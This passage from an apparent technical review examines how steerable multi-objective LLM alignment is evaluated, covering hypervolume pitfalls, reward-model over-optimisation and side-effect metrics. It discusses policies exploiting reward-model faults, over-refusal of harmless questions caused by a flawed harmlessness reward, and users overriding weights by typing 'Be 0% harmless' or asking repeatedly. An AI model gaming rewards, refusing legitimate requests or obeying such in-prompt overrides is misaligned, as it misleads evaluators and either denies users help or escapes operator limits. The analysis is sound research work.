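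Turning hypervolume into a percentage doesn't solve this. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) trains models to design circuits with low power use, delay and area. Each method's score is its hypervolume divided by that of the best designs found by all the methods together. The paper's own method reached 43.2% with one base model. Adding a stronger baseline to the comparison could lower that figure even if the method's circuits stayed the same.

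A reference point that is too high causes a different problem. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that any result outside the region it bounds is not counted. In the locked-car example with β = 0.25, using the reference policy's scores of (0.58, 0.58) as the reference point would leave only the equal-weights policy, because the other four optimal policies tabulated earlier each score below 0.58 on one objective.

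*APEX* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference point can matter. It trains an image generator for legible text, human preference, freedom from distortions and aesthetic appeal. With the base model's scores as the reference point, its hypervolume was 10.9 times that of training with fixed weights. With a lower reference point taken from early training, the ratio was 3.2, although that comparison also used ten checkpoints per method instead of one. Using the lower reference point with only the final scores gives a ratio of about 2.3. A model specialized for legible text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its hypervolume relative to the base model's scores was zero because its distortion score slipped from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32.

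Watanabe (2023) explains in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* that rescaling a reward doesn't change how methods rank by hypervolume if the reference point is rescaled too, because every method's hypervolume is multiplied by the same factor. But rescaling doesn't correct a badly placed reference point. Watanabe gives an example with two losses, where lower is better and the reference point is 1.1 for each. The first loss varies only between 0 and 0.00001, and the second between 0 and 1. Bringing the first into its best 1% barely changes the hypervolume, while bringing the second from its worst value into its best 1% multiplies it by 10.9. A method can therefore get a high hypervolume by improving one objective and neglecting the other. Watanabe recommends a reference point close to the worst achievable results.

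*On Scalability* sets the reference point using randomly sampled solutions rather than taking it from the competing methods. Language model developers could similarly fix the point before training any of the methods, with enough margin to include the specialists.

### Results at the weights people asked for

Hypervolume depends only on which results a model can produce, not on the weights that produce them. A model that always gives the result meant for the opposite weights therefore has the same hypervolume as one that follows the requested weights.

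Some measures of user benefit have the same blind spot. Expected utility, as Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is the average over possible weights of the best weighted reward in the whole set of results S:

EU = E_w [ max over r in S of w·r ]

The maximum means that an imaginary user looks through all the results afterwards and picks the best. The inner product instead uses r(w), the result the model gave when asked for w:

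IP = E_w [ w·r(w) ]

The table compares three models for the locked-car example with β = 0.25, each tested at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The first follows the best policy for each weight. The second swaps the two weights. The third always follows the best policy for equal weights. Hypervolume is measured from (0, 0). The last two columns give the lowest weighted reward across the five tests and the difference between the highest and the lowest.

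| Model | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Inner product | Worst case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Swaps the weights | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Ignores the weights | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

The first two models have the same hypervolume and expected utility, but their inner products differ. *UniARM* (2026), a method for steering models as they generate text, reports hypervolume and the inner product, which together would reveal both faulty models.

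Expected utility suits a family of fixed-weight models with published scores, because people can compare the results before choosing. It also suits an operator who tests several settings of a steerable model and keeps the best. The inner product is the relevant measure for someone who enters weights and uses whatever the model returns.

Unlike hypervolume, the inner product depends on the units of the rewards, so a method could rank first by doing well only on the reward with the largest scores.

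### Worst cases and gaps

An average can hide a group of users whom the model serves badly, so Lee and colleagues also report the worst case and the gap. They warn that a model can have a small gap because it ignores the requested weights, as the third model in the table does. Panacea is a milder example in their own results for harmlessness and helpfulness. It served people with different preferences fairly evenly, with a gap of 1.25, compared with 1.16 for MAESTRO and 2.00 for Bone Soups. But it served them worse on average, with an inner product of 0.77, the lowest of the five methods, compared with 1.32 for MAESTRO and 1.12 for Bone Soups.

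Even a perfect model has a gap when the objectives conflict, as the first row of the table shows, so a gap of zero isn't the right target.

The worst case can be equally misleading. In the table, the model that ignores the weights ties with the perfect one because both do worst at equal weights, where they behave identically. The tie also depends on where the scores' zero point is set, which is arbitrary. Reward models fitted to human comparisons learn only differences between scores, so adding 1 to every helpfulness score would not change what people prefer, but it would raise the perfect model's worst case to 0.92 and leave the other model's at 0.64. Both models' gaps would become 1.00.

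We can remove this problem by subtracting the score of a separately trained model at each weight, because any constant shared by the two scores cancels. A few well-chosen weights may be enough.

### Spacing, ordering and distance from the front

Many researchers use sparsity to check that results are spread along the front. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it by sorting the N results on each objective, squaring the differences between neighbours, adding these up over all objectives and dividing by N − 1. Lower values are better. If the two ends are fixed, equal gaps give the lowest value.

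But the ends of the front aren't fixed when researchers compare methods. On a straight front, halving the length cuts sparsity to a quarter, and testing twice as many weights has about the same effect. A collapsed model scores close to zero, the best possible sparsity. Evenly spaced results can also lie well inside the front, as Jiang and colleagues found with blended specialists.

A method can find good trade-offs but space them unevenly. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), which tests a way of steering models during generation, reports that Rewarded Soups had by far the most uneven spacing, at 0.0865, compared with 0.0024 for its own method. Yet five of the seven Rewarded Soups settings were non-dominated, against four for Swiss-Knife. The paper notes that hypervolume alone would not have revealed the clumping.

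Rank correlations between requested weights and scores ignore the size of the changes, so a model whose helpfulness rises by only 0.001 at each step gets a perfect 1. Researchers also often test too few settings to detect weaker correlations reliably. With seven settings, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. *Swiss-Knife* acknowledges that its correlations for single objectives are underpowered. The only one that passed came from a variant of the method in which quality fell as the weight on quality rose.

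Hayes and colleagues prefer two measures that don't need a reference point. The ε measure is the smallest amount that would have to be added to every score in a set so that, for each point on the true front, some result in the set was at least as good on every objective. Maximal utility loss is the most utility that any user loses by choosing from the set instead of from the true front. Researchers seldom know the true front, so they often use the combined results of all the methods they compare in its place. Neither measure then penalises a method for missing good trade-offs that all the others miss too.

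Even these two measures can rank A and B from the first example differently. Measured against their combined results, A has an ε of 0.5 and B has 0.3, so ε favours B. For users with weighted-sum preferences, A's maximal utility loss is 0.1 and B's is 0.3, so utility loss favours A. The rankings differ because ε compares results objective by objective, while utility loss lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another.

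### When there is little to trade

A short front can be the correct result. When the rewards leave little to trade, even a perfectly trained steerable model will look collapsed.

The agreement rates between Lee and colleagues' reward models don't depend on any alignment method, because the responses came from a model not yet trained on the rewards. The table shows these rates beside the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Two reward models would agree 50% of the time by chance.

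| Rewards | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26% | −0.65 to −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 36% to 38% | −0.35 to −0.43 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 44% | −0.19 |
| The same, with another model for summary quality | 44% | −0.19 |

The dialogue rewards conflict, while the summarisation rewards are nearly independent. Even separately trained models cover only a narrow range of trade-offs on the summarisation rewards, so the short trade-off curve there should not be attributed to MAESTRO.

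Near-independence can't be the whole explanation, though. The last two pairs have almost the same figures, yet MAESTRO produced a range of trade-offs with one and a single point with the other. A rough calculation suggests what is missing. Suppose both rewards are normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with the same variance and a correlation of ρ. With perfect training, moving all the weight from one objective to the other changes each average reward by

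(1 − ρ) × variance / β

Changing ρ from −0.65 to −0.19 shortens this range by only 28%, while halving the variance shortens it by 50%. A reward that hardly varies across responses therefore leaves little room to steer the model, even if it conflicts with the other reward. Developers can check for this with just one specialist per objective, because the specialists will barely differ in that case.

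Takeshita and colleagues used a similar test to choose training problems. Out of 889 circuit-design problems, they kept the 78 on which smaller circuits tended to be slower, because the others gave a weak signal for learning trade-offs. This is sensible for training, but filtering the test problems the same way would make steering look more useful than it is on ordinary requests. Takeshita and colleagues instead tested on a standard benchmark, leaving out only the five of its 50 problems that failed their automatic checks.

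### What a plot can leave out

Many researchers remove dominated results before plotting a front or calculating its sparsity. Park and Sung, for example, test a policy at evenly spread preferences and score only the non-dominated results. This is reasonable when someone will choose from a set of policies. In the dam example, Hayes and colleagues plotted the policies both with and without the dominated ones. Only 11 of the 50 policies were non-dominated, but 48 were reasonably close to the front, so removing the dominated ones hid little.

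Leaving dominated results off a steerable model's trade-off curve can hide poor results at settings that users may request. If a model gives good results at four weights and poor ones at seven others, removing the seven makes the curve look good. *Swiss-Knife* reports how many settings are non-dominated for each method. Multi-objective decoding, which blends specialist models' predictions, had only two out of seven. It also had the highest safety score of any method, 0.992, but its quality score was 0.348, compared with 0.800 for Swiss-Knife.

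Removing dominated results can create an apparent trade-off out of noise. With two objectives, any set of non-dominated results slopes downwards, because otherwise one would dominate another. Suppose a collapsed model behaves identically at eleven weights, and researchers test each weight on a different small batch of prompts, so the scores scatter at random. If the errors on the two objectives are independent, about three of the eleven results will be non-dominated on average, and a line through them will look like a small front. A second test on new prompts would show that this apparent trade-off was noise. Hayes and colleagues recommend evaluating policies again, separately and thoroughly, before anyone chooses among them.

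Most plots also leave out the KL penalty and show only rewards, which favours models that have moved further from the reference policy. In the locked-car example, a model that always gives the locksmith referral has a better worst case than the perfectly trained model (0.75 compared with 0.64) and nearly as high an inner product (0.75 compared with 0.78). After subtracting the KL penalty, it scores 0.48 at every weight, while the perfectly trained model scores at least 0.61.

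Whether the comparison should include the penalty depends on the penalty's purpose. If it is only a tool to keep training stable, users care about the rewards. If distance from the reference policy is a concern, because the text may have got worse in ways the rewards don't measure, the comparison should include it. Showing the KL divergence beside each result lets readers judge.

### Tuning, computing and chance

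Developers often put more work into a new method than into the baselines. Felten and colleagues measured how much this can matter on a simulated mining cart that has to collect two kinds of ore and save fuel. They spent two days searching over 15 settings of Envelope Q-learning, an algorithm from 2019. It hardly improved during training with its default settings, but with tuned settings it came close to GPI-PD, a much newer method. Anyone who had compared GPI-PD only with the default version would have credited the new algorithm with a gain that was mostly available from tuning the old one. Felten and colleagues add that a fair comparison would require tuning GPI-PD too.

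They chose the settings using three random seeds and tested them on ten others. The best of many noisy runs is partly lucky, so testing on the same seeds would overstate how well the settings work. A comparison of methods should also count the computing used in the search. Their search took 111 training runs, so a method that works without tuning can need much less computing overall, even if a single run takes the same amount.

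The number of tested weights should match too, which it did not when MOC's eleven results faced five from separate models.

Researchers often plot a single training run, and *APEX* reports only single-run results, so differences between runs are easy to overlook. Repeating the training and averaging the hypervolumes helps, but it can hide large differences between fronts. With (0, 0) as the reference point, a run that produces only (1, 0.2) and a run that produces only (0.2, 1) both have a hypervolume of 0.2, even though they favour opposite objectives.

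Watanabe's software draws the variation directly, using what statisticians call the empirical attainment function. For any pair of scores y and S training runs, this is

α(y) = (number of runs with a result at least as good as y on both objectives) / S

The boundary of the region where α is at least 0.5 is a kind of median front, since at least half the runs reach each point on it. Shading the area between the boundaries for 0.25 and 0.75 shows how much the front moves between runs. The method works best with two objectives, because the surfaces for three are hard to read.

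Small test sets add a separate source of error. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.125 with 64 prompts and 0.018 with 3,000. Adding prompts reduces this error, but measuring the variation between training runs still requires more runs. Using the same prompts for every method usually makes differences easier to detect, because every method is tested on the same easy and hard cases.

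### A reporting checklist

A comparison of trade-off curves should include:

- the reference point, how the researchers chose it, and the ranking at a second reasonable point
- every tested result, including dominated ones, labelled with the requested weights
- the inner product and the range covered on each objective
- separately trained models at the extreme weights, and preferably at one in between
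- the KL divergence of each result from the reference policy
- the settings tried and the total computing used for each method
- the number of training runs and test prompts, and the variation across each

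## Do high reward scores show that the model does what was asked?

Most papers in this literature plot their fronts using the same reward models that guided training. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced GAPO, states that its evaluation uses the reward and cost models from fine-tuning. This is circular because a reward model only approximates people's choices and sometimes gets them wrong. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether or not they deserve their scores. If the same reward model then scores the results, its mistakes count as improvements. A wider front may therefore mean better control or more exploitation of the reward models' faults, and the plot doesn't show which.

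*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes ordinary reward models as fixed once trained and prone to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), human experts labelled the failures of image generators over-optimised on four reward models, and each reward model produced its own recognisable kind of bad picture.

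A steerable model may therefore have different faults at different settings, with each reward model's faults strongest where it has the most weight. At the ends of the range, no other reward limits them. In an experiment with a single fixed reward, Wang and colleagues combined 90% factual consistency with 10% overlap with a human-written summary, to stop the policy from exploiting the factual-consistency model. With a steerable model, a user who puts all the weight on factual consistency removes that safeguard.

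### Scoring the same responses with other reward models

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues rescored the responses that each method had already written for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that had played no part in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The front for RiC, which learns by imitating scored responses, collapsed and fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because RiC learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, so it depends on them more than the other methods do.

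This result is good evidence that MAESTRO's lead doesn't come only from exploiting its own reward models. The result for RiC is less surprising than it sounds, since RiC already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails under the original scoring. The new reward models are also trained to imitate human choices. If they share a fault with the old ones, such as a bias toward confident answers, re-scoring won't reveal it.

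### A reward for refusing harmless questions

On HH-RLHF, the re-scoring revealed that every method produced policies that refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" when harmlessness had a high weight. The original harmlessness model had rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalised them. Under the new scoring, the half of every front with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both objectives.

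The training data probably explains the fault. The original reward model was trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, crowdworkers produced this part by trying to provoke harmful responses and then choosing the more harmful of two. A refusal is usually the safer response in such conversations, so a reward model trained on few ordinary questions can easily learn to reward every refusal.

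A small example with invented scores shows what this does to a front. Suppose the model can either answer the yogurt question or refuse it, and the reference policy does each half the time. Answering scores 1 for helpfulness and refusing scores 0. The faulty harmlessness model gives the answer 0.5 and the refusal 1, while a correct one gives both 1. With β = 0.25, the best policy refuses this often:

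| Weight on helpfulness | Refusals with the faulty model | Refusals with the correct model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 27% |
| 0 | 88% | 50% |

Answering is at least as good as refusing on both objectives, so there is no real trade-off between them. Yet the faulty reward model's scores make these policies look like a good trade-off front, and a model that sensibly answered at every setting would seem to have collapsed to a single policy. With the correct reward model, the refusal rate is still 50% when all the weight is on harmlessness, which gives no reason to answer.

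Selecting responses by score can make the fault worse. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) handles unusual preferences by generating several responses at nearby, more familiar preferences and keeping the one that scores best for the original request. This method assumes that the reward model gives meaningful scores for every preference, but the yogurt refusals show that this can be false. In the yogurt example, at a helpfulness weight of 0.25, picking the best-scoring of four responses from the policy trained on the faulty reward model would raise refusals from 62% to 98%.

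Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are actually harmful, so refusing is the right response. For the same reason, BeaverTails can't detect over-refusal. The policies trained on it used the same harmlessness model, so they may refuse the yogurt question too.

Lee and colleagues' question about which animals to hunt for fun, also from BeaverTails, is borderline. Hunting is legal in many places, so MAESTRO's equal-weight response, which mentions local laws, would help most people who ask more than the refusal they get when harmlessness has all the weight.

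### Do trained methods exploit reward models more?

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, MATO, with separately trained fixed-weight models, RiC and multi-objective decoding, at six weightings of helpfulness and humour. MATO involves no training. It runs an unmodified model with a separate instruction for each objective and blends its next-token predictions, giving more weight to any objective that has fallen behind. The trained methods had smooth, well-spread fronts, but Luo and colleagues judged them more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without writing anything meaningful.

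Their example is a request for a story about nuclear physics, with a weight of 0.7 on humour. The fixed-weight model repeatedly wrote that it wasn't sure it should tell one. RiC produced a few flat sentences about the Big Bang. MATO wrote a silly story about a scientist who tries to turn breakfast cereal into energy. The humour score may partly explain the first two replies. Luo and colleagues used the same public humour classifier as Lee and colleagues, who say it favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, so a short, chatty reply could score well without containing a joke.

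A method with no reward model in training can't learn that model's faults, but the evidence that the trained methods did learn them is weak. It comes from the people who propose the rival method and rests on selected examples. Exploiting the reward model should also produce high scores, but the trained methods generally scored lower than the training-free ones in this test. Luo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to differences between the training and test data, although both came from HH-RLHF. Poorly trained baselines would explain both the low scores and the repetitive text.

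### Miscalibration and side effects

A front also omits everything that the rewards don't measure. A model might become more helpful on request but also more long-winded or formal, and the plot would show only the gain in helpfulness. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that separates requested changes from unrequested ones. In the test, a model rewrites texts. Each text is a point in a four-dimensional space, where fixed formulas measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length on a scale from 0 to 1.

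Let z₀ be the original text's position, z* the position that the user wants and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance from ẑ to z*. It has two parts:

- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. It covers both too much and too little change.
- Side effects, which the paper calls orthogonality, are the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement.

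Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model returns a text at 0.6 for both. It has made two-thirds of the requested change, so miscalibration is 0.33. It has also raised formality by 0.2, and the text has moved 0.28 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.71. The steering error is 0.22.

The main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each. Each goal changed three of the four dimensions, and the prompt described the changes in words, such as "slightly more formal". The goals covered the space evenly, so rare combinations like "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, meaning its rewrites typically moved in a direction about 46 degrees off the requested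 one. Larger models were better at getting the size of the change right, but hardly better at avoiding side effects.

Some side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing, where difficult texts tend to be formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a steering error of 0.404 when a request fit this pattern and 0.535 when a request went against it, for example by asking for a harder but less formal text. More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration, but the side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one helped, so the model could produce better rewrites, but doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031.

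Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. To keep the task simple, they used only difficulty and formality and asked for one change at a time. The averages on new texts were:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 rewrites | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
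| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole error cut it by 60%, but side effects rose slightly. Side effects were low before training partly because the model copied the text unchanged for 13% of requests, and unchanged text has no side effects. The untrained model's miscalibration was about the same as if it had never changed anything. After training, the model stopped copying. Training on either part of the error alone made the other part worse, which is a good reason to report both.

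The training also carried over to requests for two changes at once, but less well than the headline suggests. After training, average side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on the easy requests, where the changes usually go together, and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 where they usually don't. Chang and colleagues see the smaller gap as a sign of more independent control, but almost all of it closed because the easy requests got worse.

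Fixed formulas make the scoring easy to check, but the evaluation is still circular because it uses the same formulas as training. The difficulty formula counts syllables and words per sentence, so longer words raise the score even if the text is no harder to follow.

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, tested whether steering a model towards one value also affects others. They steered Llama 3.2 3B by adding directions to its internal activity, without training it on reward weights. A language model judged whether each steered answer to a question about climate change emphasised a given value, such as social justice, more than the unsteered answer did. A rate of 50% means no difference. With simple steering, the rate was 55.2% for the requested value and 49.4% for the others. When the researchers corrected for overlap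 between the directions, the rates were 56.8% and 42.9%.

Pan and colleagues score this as a rise in the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from pushing the other values below 50%. This also counts as a side effect under Chang and colleagues' definition, because a user who asks for more about social justice hasn't necessarily asked for less about costs.

### What automated judges and people add

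A language model acting as a judge can detect faults that the training rewards miss, if it is asked the right question. In the 2024 comparison where Gemini preferred CLP's summaries to those from prompting, Wang and colleagues showed Gemini each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for position. They ran the same test against Rewarded Soups on 2,000 news articles. Compared with Rewarded Soups, the win rate was 4.9% higher for the full version of CLP, 9.5% higher for the attention-only version and 3.1% lower for the output-layer version.

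When factual consistency had the higher weight, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini which summary was more concise. Their factual-consistency reward tends to favour short summaries, so the comparison shows that changing the weights visibly affected the summaries. It doesn't show that the summaries became more accurate, which is what the user would have asked for.

Judges can also disagree about how good the responses are. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate responses to 945 questions, each with four stated preferences, and counted how many responses were acceptable on all four. With Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o passed 73% of MATO's responses and 66% of those produced by listing the preferences in the prompt. Claude passed 42% of each, so MATO's seven-point lead disappeared, although the two judges ranked most methods similarly.

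Evidence from people is scarcer. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of language models that don't write strictly from left to right, two people checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts on 100 steered texts. They initially disagreed with each other about at least one quality in 47 texts. After discussing their differences, they agreed with Claude on 99% of texts for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. They were marking whether they accepted Claude's verdicts, which probably raised agreement, because it is easier to accept a plausible verdict than to reach the same one independently. The 73% is the more relevant figure for helpfulness and harmlessness because they are matters of degree, like fluency.

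That study checks a judge on attributes of style, so it doesn't show whether people notice the intended change when someone moves a control from harmlessness to helpfulness. Wang and colleagues say that new uses of CLP will probably need human evaluation, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish agreement with human judgement. To test this directly, researchers could show people pairs of responses from two settings, without revealing the weights, and ask which is more helpful, which is safer and what else differs.

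### Who may move the control

A steerable model trained on the whole range of weights can be set to give harmlessness zero weight. Wang and colleagues warn that this flexibility raises the risk of behaviour "contrary to societal norms and values". They call for vetting and for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

How the model receives its reward weights affects who can choose that setting. MAESTRO reads them from text at the start of the prompt. An operator can write that text and limit the numbers, but a user could type "Be 0% harmless" further down, and nothing in MAESTRO's training teaches the model to ignore it. In CLP, the weights select the model's parameters before it reads the prompt, so a user's text can't change them. But anyone with a copy of the parameters can mix them in any proportion, perhaps including the negative weights that Shi and colleagues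 used to make a blend of specialists more harmful.

Operators can limit the allowed weights, but in the locked-car example with β = 0.25, someone who keeps asking is still likely to get full instructions. The best policy gives them 72% of the time when helpfulness has all the weight. Capping the helpfulness weight at 0.75 reduces this to 47%, but someone who asks four times still has a 92% chance of getting full instructions at least once. A cap of 0.5 reduces the rate to 21%, and the chance over four attempts to 61%. Because the same weight applies to both questions, the 0.5 cap also raises refusals of the harmless yogurt question from 2% to 27% when the harmlessness model is faulty.

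Most public products would do better if developers set a fixed safety requirement for every response and let users adjust only qualities such as humour, length or detail. Training a model this way still takes care. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* reports that in Safe RLHF, an earlier method that treats safety as a constraint, the weight on harmlessness fell quickly and the model learned too little about it. This criticism also comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

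Some operators have good reasons to want a wider range of settings. A poison-control service needs direct answers about overdoses, while a homework helper for children can refuse to give them. It makes sense to give known, accountable operators a wider range than anonymous users, provided the limits are enforced outside the prompt. Each operator's range also determines how much testing the model needs, since red-teaming at the default setting reveals little about how the model behaves at the ends of the range.
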